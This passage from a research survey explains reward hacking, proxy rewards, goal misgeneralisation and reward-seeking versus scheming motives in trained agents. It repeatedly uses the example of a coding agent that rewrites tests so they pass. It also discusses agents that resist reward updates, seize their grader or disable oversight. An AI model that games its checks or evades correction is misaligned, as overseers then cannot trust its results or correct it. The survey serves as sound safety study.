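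The argument is therefore strongest for agents with long-term plans and many ways to act, and weak for agents confined to short, closed tasks. This supports restricting both time and access. But developers want agents that can work for weeks with internet access, and these agents come much closer to meeting the fifth assumption.

### Short episodes and short-sighted policies

A policy trained on short episodes can still behave in far-sighted ways, even if its training rewarded each step separately. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models first learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs.

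Suppose one coding agent cares only about today's test score, while another wants to influence the company for years and knows that good scores will keep it in use. If both write the same code during training, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. Short episodes remove the pressure to develop long-term aims, but they don't penalise an agent that already has them from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation and note that a model with a "character" from elsewhere in its training might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded. Experiments are needed to find out whether models that seek reward confine themselves to the current episode.

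Even a perfectly short-sighted agent can begin a long-term hack by accident if the first step happens to earn a high reward on its own. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always mean more reward. Because of such accidents, they could not prove that a short horizon excludes any particular class of hack. They consider finding a hack by accident much less dangerous than searching for one, because few harmful long-term plans in the real world are likely to look good at every step.

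## The view that no fixed reward can contain a capable optimiser

An agent with short episodes and a reward channel it cannot tamper with still optimises its reward function, so if that function is wrong, the agent produces the wrong result. Some researchers think this problem has no general solution as long as the reward function stays fixed.

Marklund and colleagues argue that a reward function contains a limited amount of information about what people want, because designers either write it as a program of limited length or have a machine learn it from a limited number of human judgements. A capable agent can bring about far more situations than anyone could check. The reward will be badly wrong in some of them, and an agent that searches for high scores will tend to find the ones where the error raises the score. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can correct any error they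 know about, but designers can't list every possible failure in advance.

Several theorems support parts of this argument. They make different assumptions about the agent and the errors, and some are open to serious doubt.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could be sure that improving a policy by the proxy never makes it worse by the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

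J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreements, so an unhackable proxy can ignore some differences between policies. One that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, but trivial. The coding agent's cap of 0.6, which made all three plans tie, is an example. At the other extreme, an equivalent proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The interesting question is whether anything lies in between.

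In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans a house with three rooms and earns the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outranks the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
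| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outrank the kitchen alone |

The table assumes that the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, which gives it eight possible policies. With so few policies, the designer can sometimes leave out the kitchen or ignore that some rooms matter more.

The proxy in the top row stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, it earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, it earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

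The reason is geometric. Each policy is a point with three coordinates, the probabilities of cleaning each room, and expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The true reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 1, 1) and the proxy in the direction (1, 1, 0). Whenever two such directions differ, some small change in the probabilities raises one reward and lowers the other, and a robot that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change. The only proxies that avoid this are those with the same direction as the true reward, which are equivalent to it, and those with no direction at all, which are trivial.

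Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds over all stochastic policies in any environment with finitely many situations and actions. For tasks with many steps, the coordinates are the policy's visit counts, with later visits counting for less (its occupancy measure). The result also holds for any smaller set of policies that has volume, meaning that it includes all the slight variations on at least one policy. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by considering only policies that are nearly deterministic or score close to the maximum. The set of policies within a KL budget of a base policy also has volume if the base policy gives every action some probability. Such a budget limits how much harm a misleading proxy can do, but it doesn't make the proxy unhackable.

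For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial, non-equivalent unhackable proxy always exists. One way to find one is to change the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. The two policies tie at that point, and the reward there is an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or tie them all, because each policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts.

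Safe proxies of this kind can be scarce. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two situations and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. A reward function can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. For each of those 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can tie without making the reward trivial.

They also depend on the list of policies being complete. The coding agent's target of 0.8 gave the ordinary fix −0.2, the careful fix 0 and rewriting the tests −0.2. It is unhackable for those three plans because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. But tossing a coin between the careful fix and rewriting the tests scores −0.1 on average, which is higher than the ordinary fix, even though its true reward is lower. Adding a fourth plan, rewriting the tests to give a score of exactly 0.8, also makes the target hackable.

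A perfect reward wouldn't remove the problem if the agent had a flawed model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such an agent will still rank some policies in the wrong order when the set of policies is large. Limiting the agent to a finite set doesn't generally prevent this. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid such mistakes if the designer tolerates small errors.

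Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if it gives a low score to some elaborate behaviour that would solve climate change, even though the robot would never discover it. *Correlated Proxies* similarly objects that the definition excludes every proxy except a rescaled version of the true reward. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore small disagreements, or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it. Their theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict how much harm will follow.

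### Leaving something out

Ignoring the kitchen does little harm if the kitchen merely stays dirty, but more if the agent can improve the other rooms by moving their rubbish there. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the second kind of case. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources and the proxy covers only some of them.

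One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose all four attributes start at 4, for a total utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. The system first uses the spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to 5.83 each, which brings total utility to 19.7. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being until both reach zero, which raises revenue and engagement to 7.07 each. The proxy is then at its maximum, but total utility is 14.1, less than at the start.

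The loss in this case is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising the proxy eventually brings utility below any chosen level, whatever method the agent uses, if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

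Diminishing returns can produce this result. If two attributes x and y can add up to at most 10, and contribute 1 − e^(−x) and 1 − e^(−y) to utility, an equal split gives a total utility of 1.99. An agent that cares only about x might push it to 15 and y to −5, for a total of −146. At x = 20 and y = −10, the total is about −22,000. The total keeps falling because x can never contribute more than 1, while the loss from lowering y has no limit.

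The proof assumes that increasing a counted attribute always increases the proxy reward, so it covers saturating rewards but not hard caps. If the reward stopped rising at x = 5, the agent would have no reason to take more resources from y beyond that point, although uncertainty about whether x had reached 5 could give it one.

### Values that are almost right

Neth criticised this model, pointing out that a proxy might cover every attribute in a simplified way instead of leaving some out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and study proxies of this kind, along with others that agree with human values almost everywhere.

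They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a target value function, a starting probability for each state of the world, and a number k, the optimising power. It returns new probabilities that meet four conditions:

1. At k = 0, the probabilities stay the same.
2. Raising k never lowers the expected value of the target.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of ending in a state above any level short of the target's maximum approaches 1.
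4. As k grows without limit, the expected value of the target approaches its maximum.

For values with upper and lower limits, conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent. The best KL-penalised policy fits the definition, with k equal to 1/β. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if every optimiser that pursues it drives expected human value to its minimum as k grows, from any starting point that gives every state a nonzero probability.

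They give the example of an agent that controls two switches on a railway. Each switch can send a train straight on or make it turn, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

If the four settings start out equally likely, the rule behind the KL-penalised policy raises the probability of a crash from 25 per cent to 31 per cent at k = 1, 70 per cent at k = 10 and 99 per cent at k = 50.

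The agent here is wrong about a quarter of the settings, so a test would easily reveal the problem. But 20 switches have more than a million settings, and an error about a single setting can still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a test can exclude every catastrophic proxy in a finite world only if it requires agreement on every state. In a continuous world, even a very demanding test passes some catastrophic proxies, because a proxy can match human values everywhere except in a narrow spike around the worst state.

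The values in both results lie between 0 and 1, so a maximum alone doesn't make a proxy safe. It helps if people regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then usually has to be wrong about all of them, as well as about at least one bad state.

Rewarding every attribute that people care about doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent may weigh those attributes differently than people do. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but put too much weight on the number of meals. It could then buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The damage depends on which combinations of meals and satisfaction are possible, since the agent will never choose one if it could reach another that is better on both.

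These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't establish how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the risk, one would need to assign a probability to each proxy, perhaps by assuming that training favours simple ones.

### How much information a safe reward needs

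Marklund and colleagues treat the true reward and the environment as uncertain, and ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for the average result to be acceptable.

The theorem covers consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it. A designer can therefore reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. The designer chooses a proxy reward in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

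Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an average true reward below a safety threshold, which the designer sets between two reference values. The contemporary value is the best average true reward from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best average true reward from a highly capable agent whose reward function is unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition, so the researchers expect the primordial value to be much lower.

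The theorem also uses the attainability of an outcome. For each possible environment, take the highest probability with which any policy could bring about that outcome, then average over the environments. If α is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, a proxy that meets the safety threshold V must contain at least

(1/α) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent earns. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one with probability V of success and one with probability b.

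With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, this KL factor is 2.33 bits. Attainability then determines the total.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,330 bits | 291 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.33 million bits | 291 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 2.33 billion bits | 291 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits | 291 gigabytes |

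A designer could easily supply 291 kilobytes, about the length of a short novel, although a data set of that size might contain much less information about the true reward. Supplying 291 gigabytes of relevant information would be far harder. The baseline matters much less than attainability. Lowering the baseline a hundredfold, to 0.0001, would raise the KL factor only to 5.64 bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simplified case. Every possible outcome has a label from 1 to 1,000,000, and the environment allows only outcomes with one particular label, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The agent will choose the permitted outcome with the highest proxy reward, so for most of the million labels, the proxy must rank a good outcome first among those with that label. The proxy therefore has to contain a contingency plan with a million entries of a few bits each.

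For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan would need millions or billions of them. But in their own analysis, the KL factor reflects the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one random outcome in a hundred were safe, picking one out would take less than seven bits. It would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They might be that rare if nearly all possible records were gibberish, but then the result depends heavily on what counts as an outcome.

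The formula also implies, oddly, that the designer would need to identify only one good outcome if the agent could bring about any outcome it chose, because attainability would then be 1. The number of good outcomes the designer must identify becomes large when most outcomes are unattainable and the designer can't tell which ones.

### Do similar outcomes have similar rewards?

The most doubtful assumption in this theorem is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If so, knowing that people hate one blackout would give no information about how they feel about another. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

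Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Every outcome within a group has the same true reward, but different groups are still independent. The same bound holds, except that α is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. In a deterministic world where that was always true, a group would be no more attainable than any single outcome in it.

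In the opposite case, each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable is then 63 per cent, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. The real world must lie between these extremes. A capable agent could probably keep an electricity grid running in many slightly different ways, which suggests that some groups are much more attainable than their individual outcomes. But a few broad groups wouldn't capture everything people care about.

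Developers hope that a learned reward will exploit such similarities. A network that has learned to give low scores to some blackouts will probably give a low score to a new one. But networks can learn misleading shortcuts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) mentions an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and could fail when an insect appeared somewhere else. A reward model with a similar shortcut might score ordinary results accurately and still give a high score to an unusual result that nobody wants. Average accuracy therefore can't show whether a reward will contain a strong optimiser, because the optimiser selects results for their high scores.

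### How much optimisation is safe?

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. For any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget and some positive optimisation pressure together give a better average outcome than the contemporary value. The pressure λ is 1/β in a KL-penalised policy whose base is an even mix of the best uninformed policies. The law requires only that some of these policies can turn out better than others.

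The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. As λ begins to rise from zero, the average true reward rises at a rate equal to the scaling factor multiplied by the average variance in true reward among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must raise the average true reward.

For other proxies, the initial rate is the average covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. For the coding agent, it is about 0.003, so slight pressure improves the result. The best level of pressure was near β = 0.13, or λ = 7.7, but calculating it required the true reward of every plan. Goldilocks' law proves that a helpful level exists, but not where it is, how large the gain would be, or whether the designer's own proxy is one of those that work.

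Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They build on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the harm from over-optimising depends on how rare large errors in the proxy are. To apply that result, a designer would need to know the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal, but designers use a proxy because they can't write down the goal.

This argument is a strong objection to calculating the breaking point from theory, but people can often judge individual results even if they can't write down a general rule. A developer can therefore have people rate results during training and stop when the ratings fall. This works best when results decline gradually, and is much less reliable for rare disasters such as the coding agent's rewritten tests.

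Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. But their argument also makes such a limit hard to set, because developers who don't know the breaking point can't know how large a margin to leave. They also describe harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default for general-purpose systems, but the results they cite apply to particular families of distributions and don't show how common it is.

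### Agents that don't maximise perfectly

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the agent finds the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and the results of Cross and colleagues concern optimising power that grows without limit. Real training meets neither condition. Maier and colleagues list three reasons why a trained model falls short of even a perfect objective: the network can represent only some policies, the training data are limited, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best solution. They see these errors as a further source of danger, because the model may behave unpredictably in new situations. But these errors also mean that theorems about perfect maximisers don't apply directly to trained models.

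Developers also usually stop training a model and then use it with its weights fixed. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system isn't explicitly maximising a consequentialist reward while people use it, and they leave open when it would be safe. For agents that search for high-scoring plans, it is reasonable to argue that more capable ones will come closer to the maximum reward, so the theorems show what will happen as these agents become more capable. But the theorems don't establish how close an agent has to come before the harm begins.

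Another way to avoid Marklund and colleagues' theorem is to reward actions directly, for example by training the agent to imitate people. MONA partly does this through its approval reward, though that reward can keep the agent from learning methods that its overseers don't understand.

### Changing the reward during use

Even if every fixed proxy eventually fails, a designer might be able to keep replacing the proxy. Marklund and colleagues consider this approach promising. The designer can give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. The designer then doesn't need to plan for every contingency at the start. The theorems cover only rewards that stay fixed, so they don't rule this approach out.

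Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how updating could work in their model. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility people get per unit of resource put into it. In the content example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the attribute with the lowest level is the most valuable to improve. If revenue is 7, engagement 5, diversity 4 and well-being 3, a designer who can measure two attributes should now reward diversity and well-being. Once these have improved, the designer checks again and may choose a different pair.

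They prove that each round improves total utility if the designer always chooses the most sensitive attributes and updates the proxy often enough. This assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. An inefficient agent might destroy most of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off immediately. The improvement also stops once the best attribute outside the proxy is as sensitive as those in it.

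The guarantee is stronger if the agent holds the omitted attributes constant, because every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, even if the designer never updates the proxy. If the designer does update it, and each time has the agent trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one, the process converges to the best possible state. In the content example, all four attributes end at 5, for a total of 20. But the agent must avoid affecting things that nobody has told it about, and a designer who could list them all could have put them in the reward.

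Updating the reward also works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and lets them do it. The agent may have a reason to prevent the update, like the rock-collecting agent that avoided its user.

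## The view that a trained policy need not pursue its reward

The rock-collecting agent avoided its user because it planned with a reward function that its designers had given it. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no such built-in function, because nobody writes a goal into its weights. It may end up pursuing reward, pursuing something else, or following habits that don't amount to a goal.

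Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained policy need not pursue its reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimiser would rather press the button than tidy. Turner doesn't expect the robot to become one. During training, its network processes information about rubbish, bins and the position of its arm, so each press strengthens the computations that find rubbish and move it. Training doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because none of them has ever led to a press. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something an agent must want.

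### One training step

Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, which adjust a policy directly from the results of its actions. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action a, receives the reward r, and the algorithm changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = η × r × ∇ ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action and η is a step size the designer chooses. The gradient ∇ ln p(a) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. The direction of the update therefore comes from what the agent did, and the reward only sets how far to move.

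In the simplest policy for the coding agent, each plan has one adjustable score z, and its probability p is proportional to e^z. The formula changes the chosen plan's score by η × r × (1 − p) and every other plan's score by −η × r × p. Suppose the agent makes an ordinary fix and η is 1.

| Plan | Reward it would earn | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
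| Ordinary fix (chosen) | 0.6 | +0.0600 | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Careful fix | 0.8 | −0.0594 | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewriting the tests | 1.0 | −0.0006 | 0.100% | 0.095% |

The calculation doesn't use the rewards of 0.8 and 1.0, and both of the plans with higher rewards became less likely. If the agent fixed 1,000 bugs with its original probabilities, there would be a 37 per cent chance that it never rewrote the tests, and its training would then contain no information about the reward for rewriting them.

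An action that the agent never tries can still become more likely. Most algorithms subtract the average reward, which is 0.62 here, so the ordinary fix scores slightly below average and the other plans become slightly more likely. Actions in a real network also share weights, so strengthening one trick can make a similar one more likely. But neither effect depends on the reward the untried action would have received.

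Once the agent tries rewriting the tests, the habit can grow quickly. With the average subtracted, a single success doubles the plan's probability, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. An agent can learn to rewrite tests from a few lucky attempts without representing its reward, just as the CoastRunners boat learned to circle. So Turner's argument doesn't imply that agents will leave flawed tests alone.

Textbooks prove that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, the algorithm would eventually send the agent to get it. Turner argues that these proofs don't apply to agents in the real world, which can't explore everything because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy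 itself.

### What this means for ceilings

If Turner is right, an agent that seizes its reward channel and holds the reward at its maximum is only one possible product of training. Anyone who predicts such an agent has to explain how training would strengthen the pursuit of reward in particular. But an agent with other goals may have a reason to seize the channel too. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change its values.

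The argument also implies that a ceiling on an agent's reward need not limit how much the agent tries to produce. Suppose a factory agent's reward stops rising at 1,000 paperclips. One policy makes 1,000 and stops, while another makes as many as it can. If the factory never has enough wire for more than 1,000 during training, the two policies behave identically. If it has more wire, the second policy makes too many but still earns the full reward, so training doesn't favour the first. A homeostatic target would penalise the excess, but only in training runs where the agent had enough wire to overshoot.

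A reward ceiling also stops affecting the policy when training ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that a finished network's output no longer depends on the objective used to train it. If the second factory policy is deployed in a larger factory with its weights fixed, the old reward function will not stop it at 1,000.

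A KL penalty restricts the policy whatever goal the network has learned. But it applies only to situations that come up during training, so it doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave in very different ones.

### Networks that search for themselves

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because its designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it.

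The training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for good weights. The network it produces may also be an optimiser, for example if it learns to predict the results of several plans and pick the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Training selects an objective that produces good results during training, so the mesa-objective may differ from the reward in other situations. If every door in the training mazes is red and nothing else is, an agent that looks for doors earns the same reward as one that looks for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent goes to a door and the second to a red object.

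"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines outer alignment as the problem of matching the reward to the designer's intention, and inner alignment as the problem of matching the network's objective to the reward. A more accurate reward helps only with outer alignment. Limits on training may not limit the network either. A designer could cap the reward and optimise only lightly during training, and still get a network that searches hard for plans that serve its own objective.

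Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions under which training produces such networks are very poorly understood. Their main example is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who sometimes choose not to have children. They offer it as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Training can also give a network the wrong goal without giving it an internal search, and this case is easier to test.

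### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. This occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that earns little reward there. It differs from a failure of skill, in which the agent gets stuck.

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but in training the agent would get the same reward whether it was pursuing the coin or just going right.

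Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* at the company Aligned AI. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels. A simple program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5 per cent. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

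Each level of this game contained one coin, so the reward was already capped, but the cap didn't limit how long the agent kept trying to go right. Reducing the reward for the coin from 10 to 1 would not have distinguished the two goals either, since an agent pursuing either goal would have earned 1.

To check which goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and its predictions were highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So training on the same reward had led the critic to favour the wall and the policy to favour going right, and neither had learned to favour the coin.

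In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

An example from DeepMind supports Turner's point more directly, because the agent could see its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as input, so it had the information to notice the mistake,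 but it kept following and collecting penalties.

More varied training helped in several of these cases. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's proprietary algorithm to find two possible goals that fitted the original training. After a person picked the right one and the agent trained on it in the new levels, it got the coin 71.7 per cent of the time. Both remedies require someone to know which situations will matter. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay the same throughout training, and a designer can't vary them all.

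These experiments show that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples reveal little about how common the problem is because they were built to display it. The agents were also small and knew nothing about how they were trained, so they could hardly have learned to pursue their grader's approval.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

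One objection to Turner is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

This reply is weaker when the tasks vary. If a model is trained on bug fixes, mazes and sonnets, passing tests accompanies reward in some tasks and rhyming well in others, while satisfying the grader accompanies reward in all of them. Turner concedes that broad training could strengthen reward-based computations through many tasks at once, while each specialised skill is strengthened only by its own tasks. But he notes that such training would select equally hard for doing the rewarded activities themselves.

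Unlike the tidying robot, language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning and graders before their own reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing computations about reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

*Physics of RL* turns the point about variety into a toy model. In each environment, a model reasons about how to get reward with probability p, and then earns s on average. Otherwise it relies on local skill and earns l. Its expected reward is

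p × s + (1 − p) × l.

Suppose the model reasons about reward with probability p = 0.01, and scores s = 0.8 when it does and l = 0.6 when it relies on local skill. Training seldom strengthens reasoning about reward because the model rarely does it. If p and l both follow S-shaped (logistic) curves and learn at the same rate, the push towards reasoning about reward is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.002. The push towards better local skill is (1 − p) × l(1 − l), or about 0.24, which is 120 times as strong. Local skill will probably catch up first, and once l equals s there is no further push towards reasoning about reward. With 120 environments, however, the two pushes are equally strong, because every environment can strengthen the same habit of reasoning about reward, while each local skill improves only in its own environment.

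*Physics of RL* calls the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the critical diversity. In its simulations, this number rises as the starting probability p falls. The result depends on untested assumptions, mainly that reasoning about reward gives an advantage to begin with and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well but isn't reward-seeking, so a skill's usefulness across environments doesn't single out reward as the goal.

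In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains that a more brain-like AI would judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, before the true reward function had any effect. This is also why many people avoid addictive drugs that they would find highly rewarding, and why some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. But Byrnes expects continued training to bring the learned estimate closer to the reward function, until the agent exploits the function's errors. Stopping the updates early could prevent this but might leave the agent with a poorly formed goal.

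### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025. In this model, the motives in a network compete. A motive causes actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward strengthens whatever caused them. The motives that best bring about their own selection are therefore the most likely to control the network after training.

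Two follow-ups, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describe three kinds of motive that would do well:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to it. Reward-seekers are the best-known example.
- Schemers want something that selection makes possible, such as power in the long run, and earn reward in order to stay in use.
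- Kludges are bundles of learned habits that happen to earn reward in training, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering the user.

At their best, a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge all behave the same way during training, and all hack the reward when doing so earns more of it. We therefore can't tell from their rewards which kind training has produced, though they may act very differently afterwards. A reward-seeker might take control of its grader if it got the chance, and a schemer might disable oversight. A kludge probably wouldn't carry out a competent plan unlike anything in its training.

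Redwood Research gives two reasons to take reward-seekers seriously. First, every task reinforces a single goal that applies everywhere, which favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. Second, a schemer must take the extra step of working out that earning reward serves its long-term goal. If training never requires that step, it may disappear and leave a reward-seeker. But Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

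The argument describes motives that earn as much reward as possible, but Maier and colleagues stress that real training rarely reaches that maximum. The CoinRun agent looks much more like a kludge than a system with such motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could matter most.

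### What each account predicts about a lower ceiling

These accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer lowers a reward ceiling, though the predictions here are inferred from the accounts. Suppose a model has learned to rewrite tests so that all 100 pass. The developer then lowers the ceiling so that passing 80 tests, which an honest fix can reliably do, earns the full reward.

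| What the model has learned | The developer announces the new ceiling but doesn't train further | The developer trains further without announcing it |
|---|---|---|
| To seek reward | Stops rewriting the tests, if this takes any effort or risks a penalty | Stops once it works out where the ceiling is |
| To scheme | Does the same wherever it thinks its score affects its future | Does the same wherever it thinks its score affects its future |
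| A habit of rewriting tests | Continues | Continues, if every attempt earns the full reward |
| A goal of making every test pass | Continues | Continues, if every attempt earns the full reward |

In the last two rows, further training has no effect because GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt reaches the ceiling. A lower ceiling can therefore preserve a bad habit the model already has.

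A ceiling that is in place from the start of training is much less informative. Honest fixes then earn as much as rewritten tests, so every account predicts less rewriting. If such a ceiling reduces reward hacking during training, that doesn't show that the model wants reward. The accounts' predictions differ when the developer lowers the ceiling later, especially on whether announcing the lower ceiling is enough to change what the model does.

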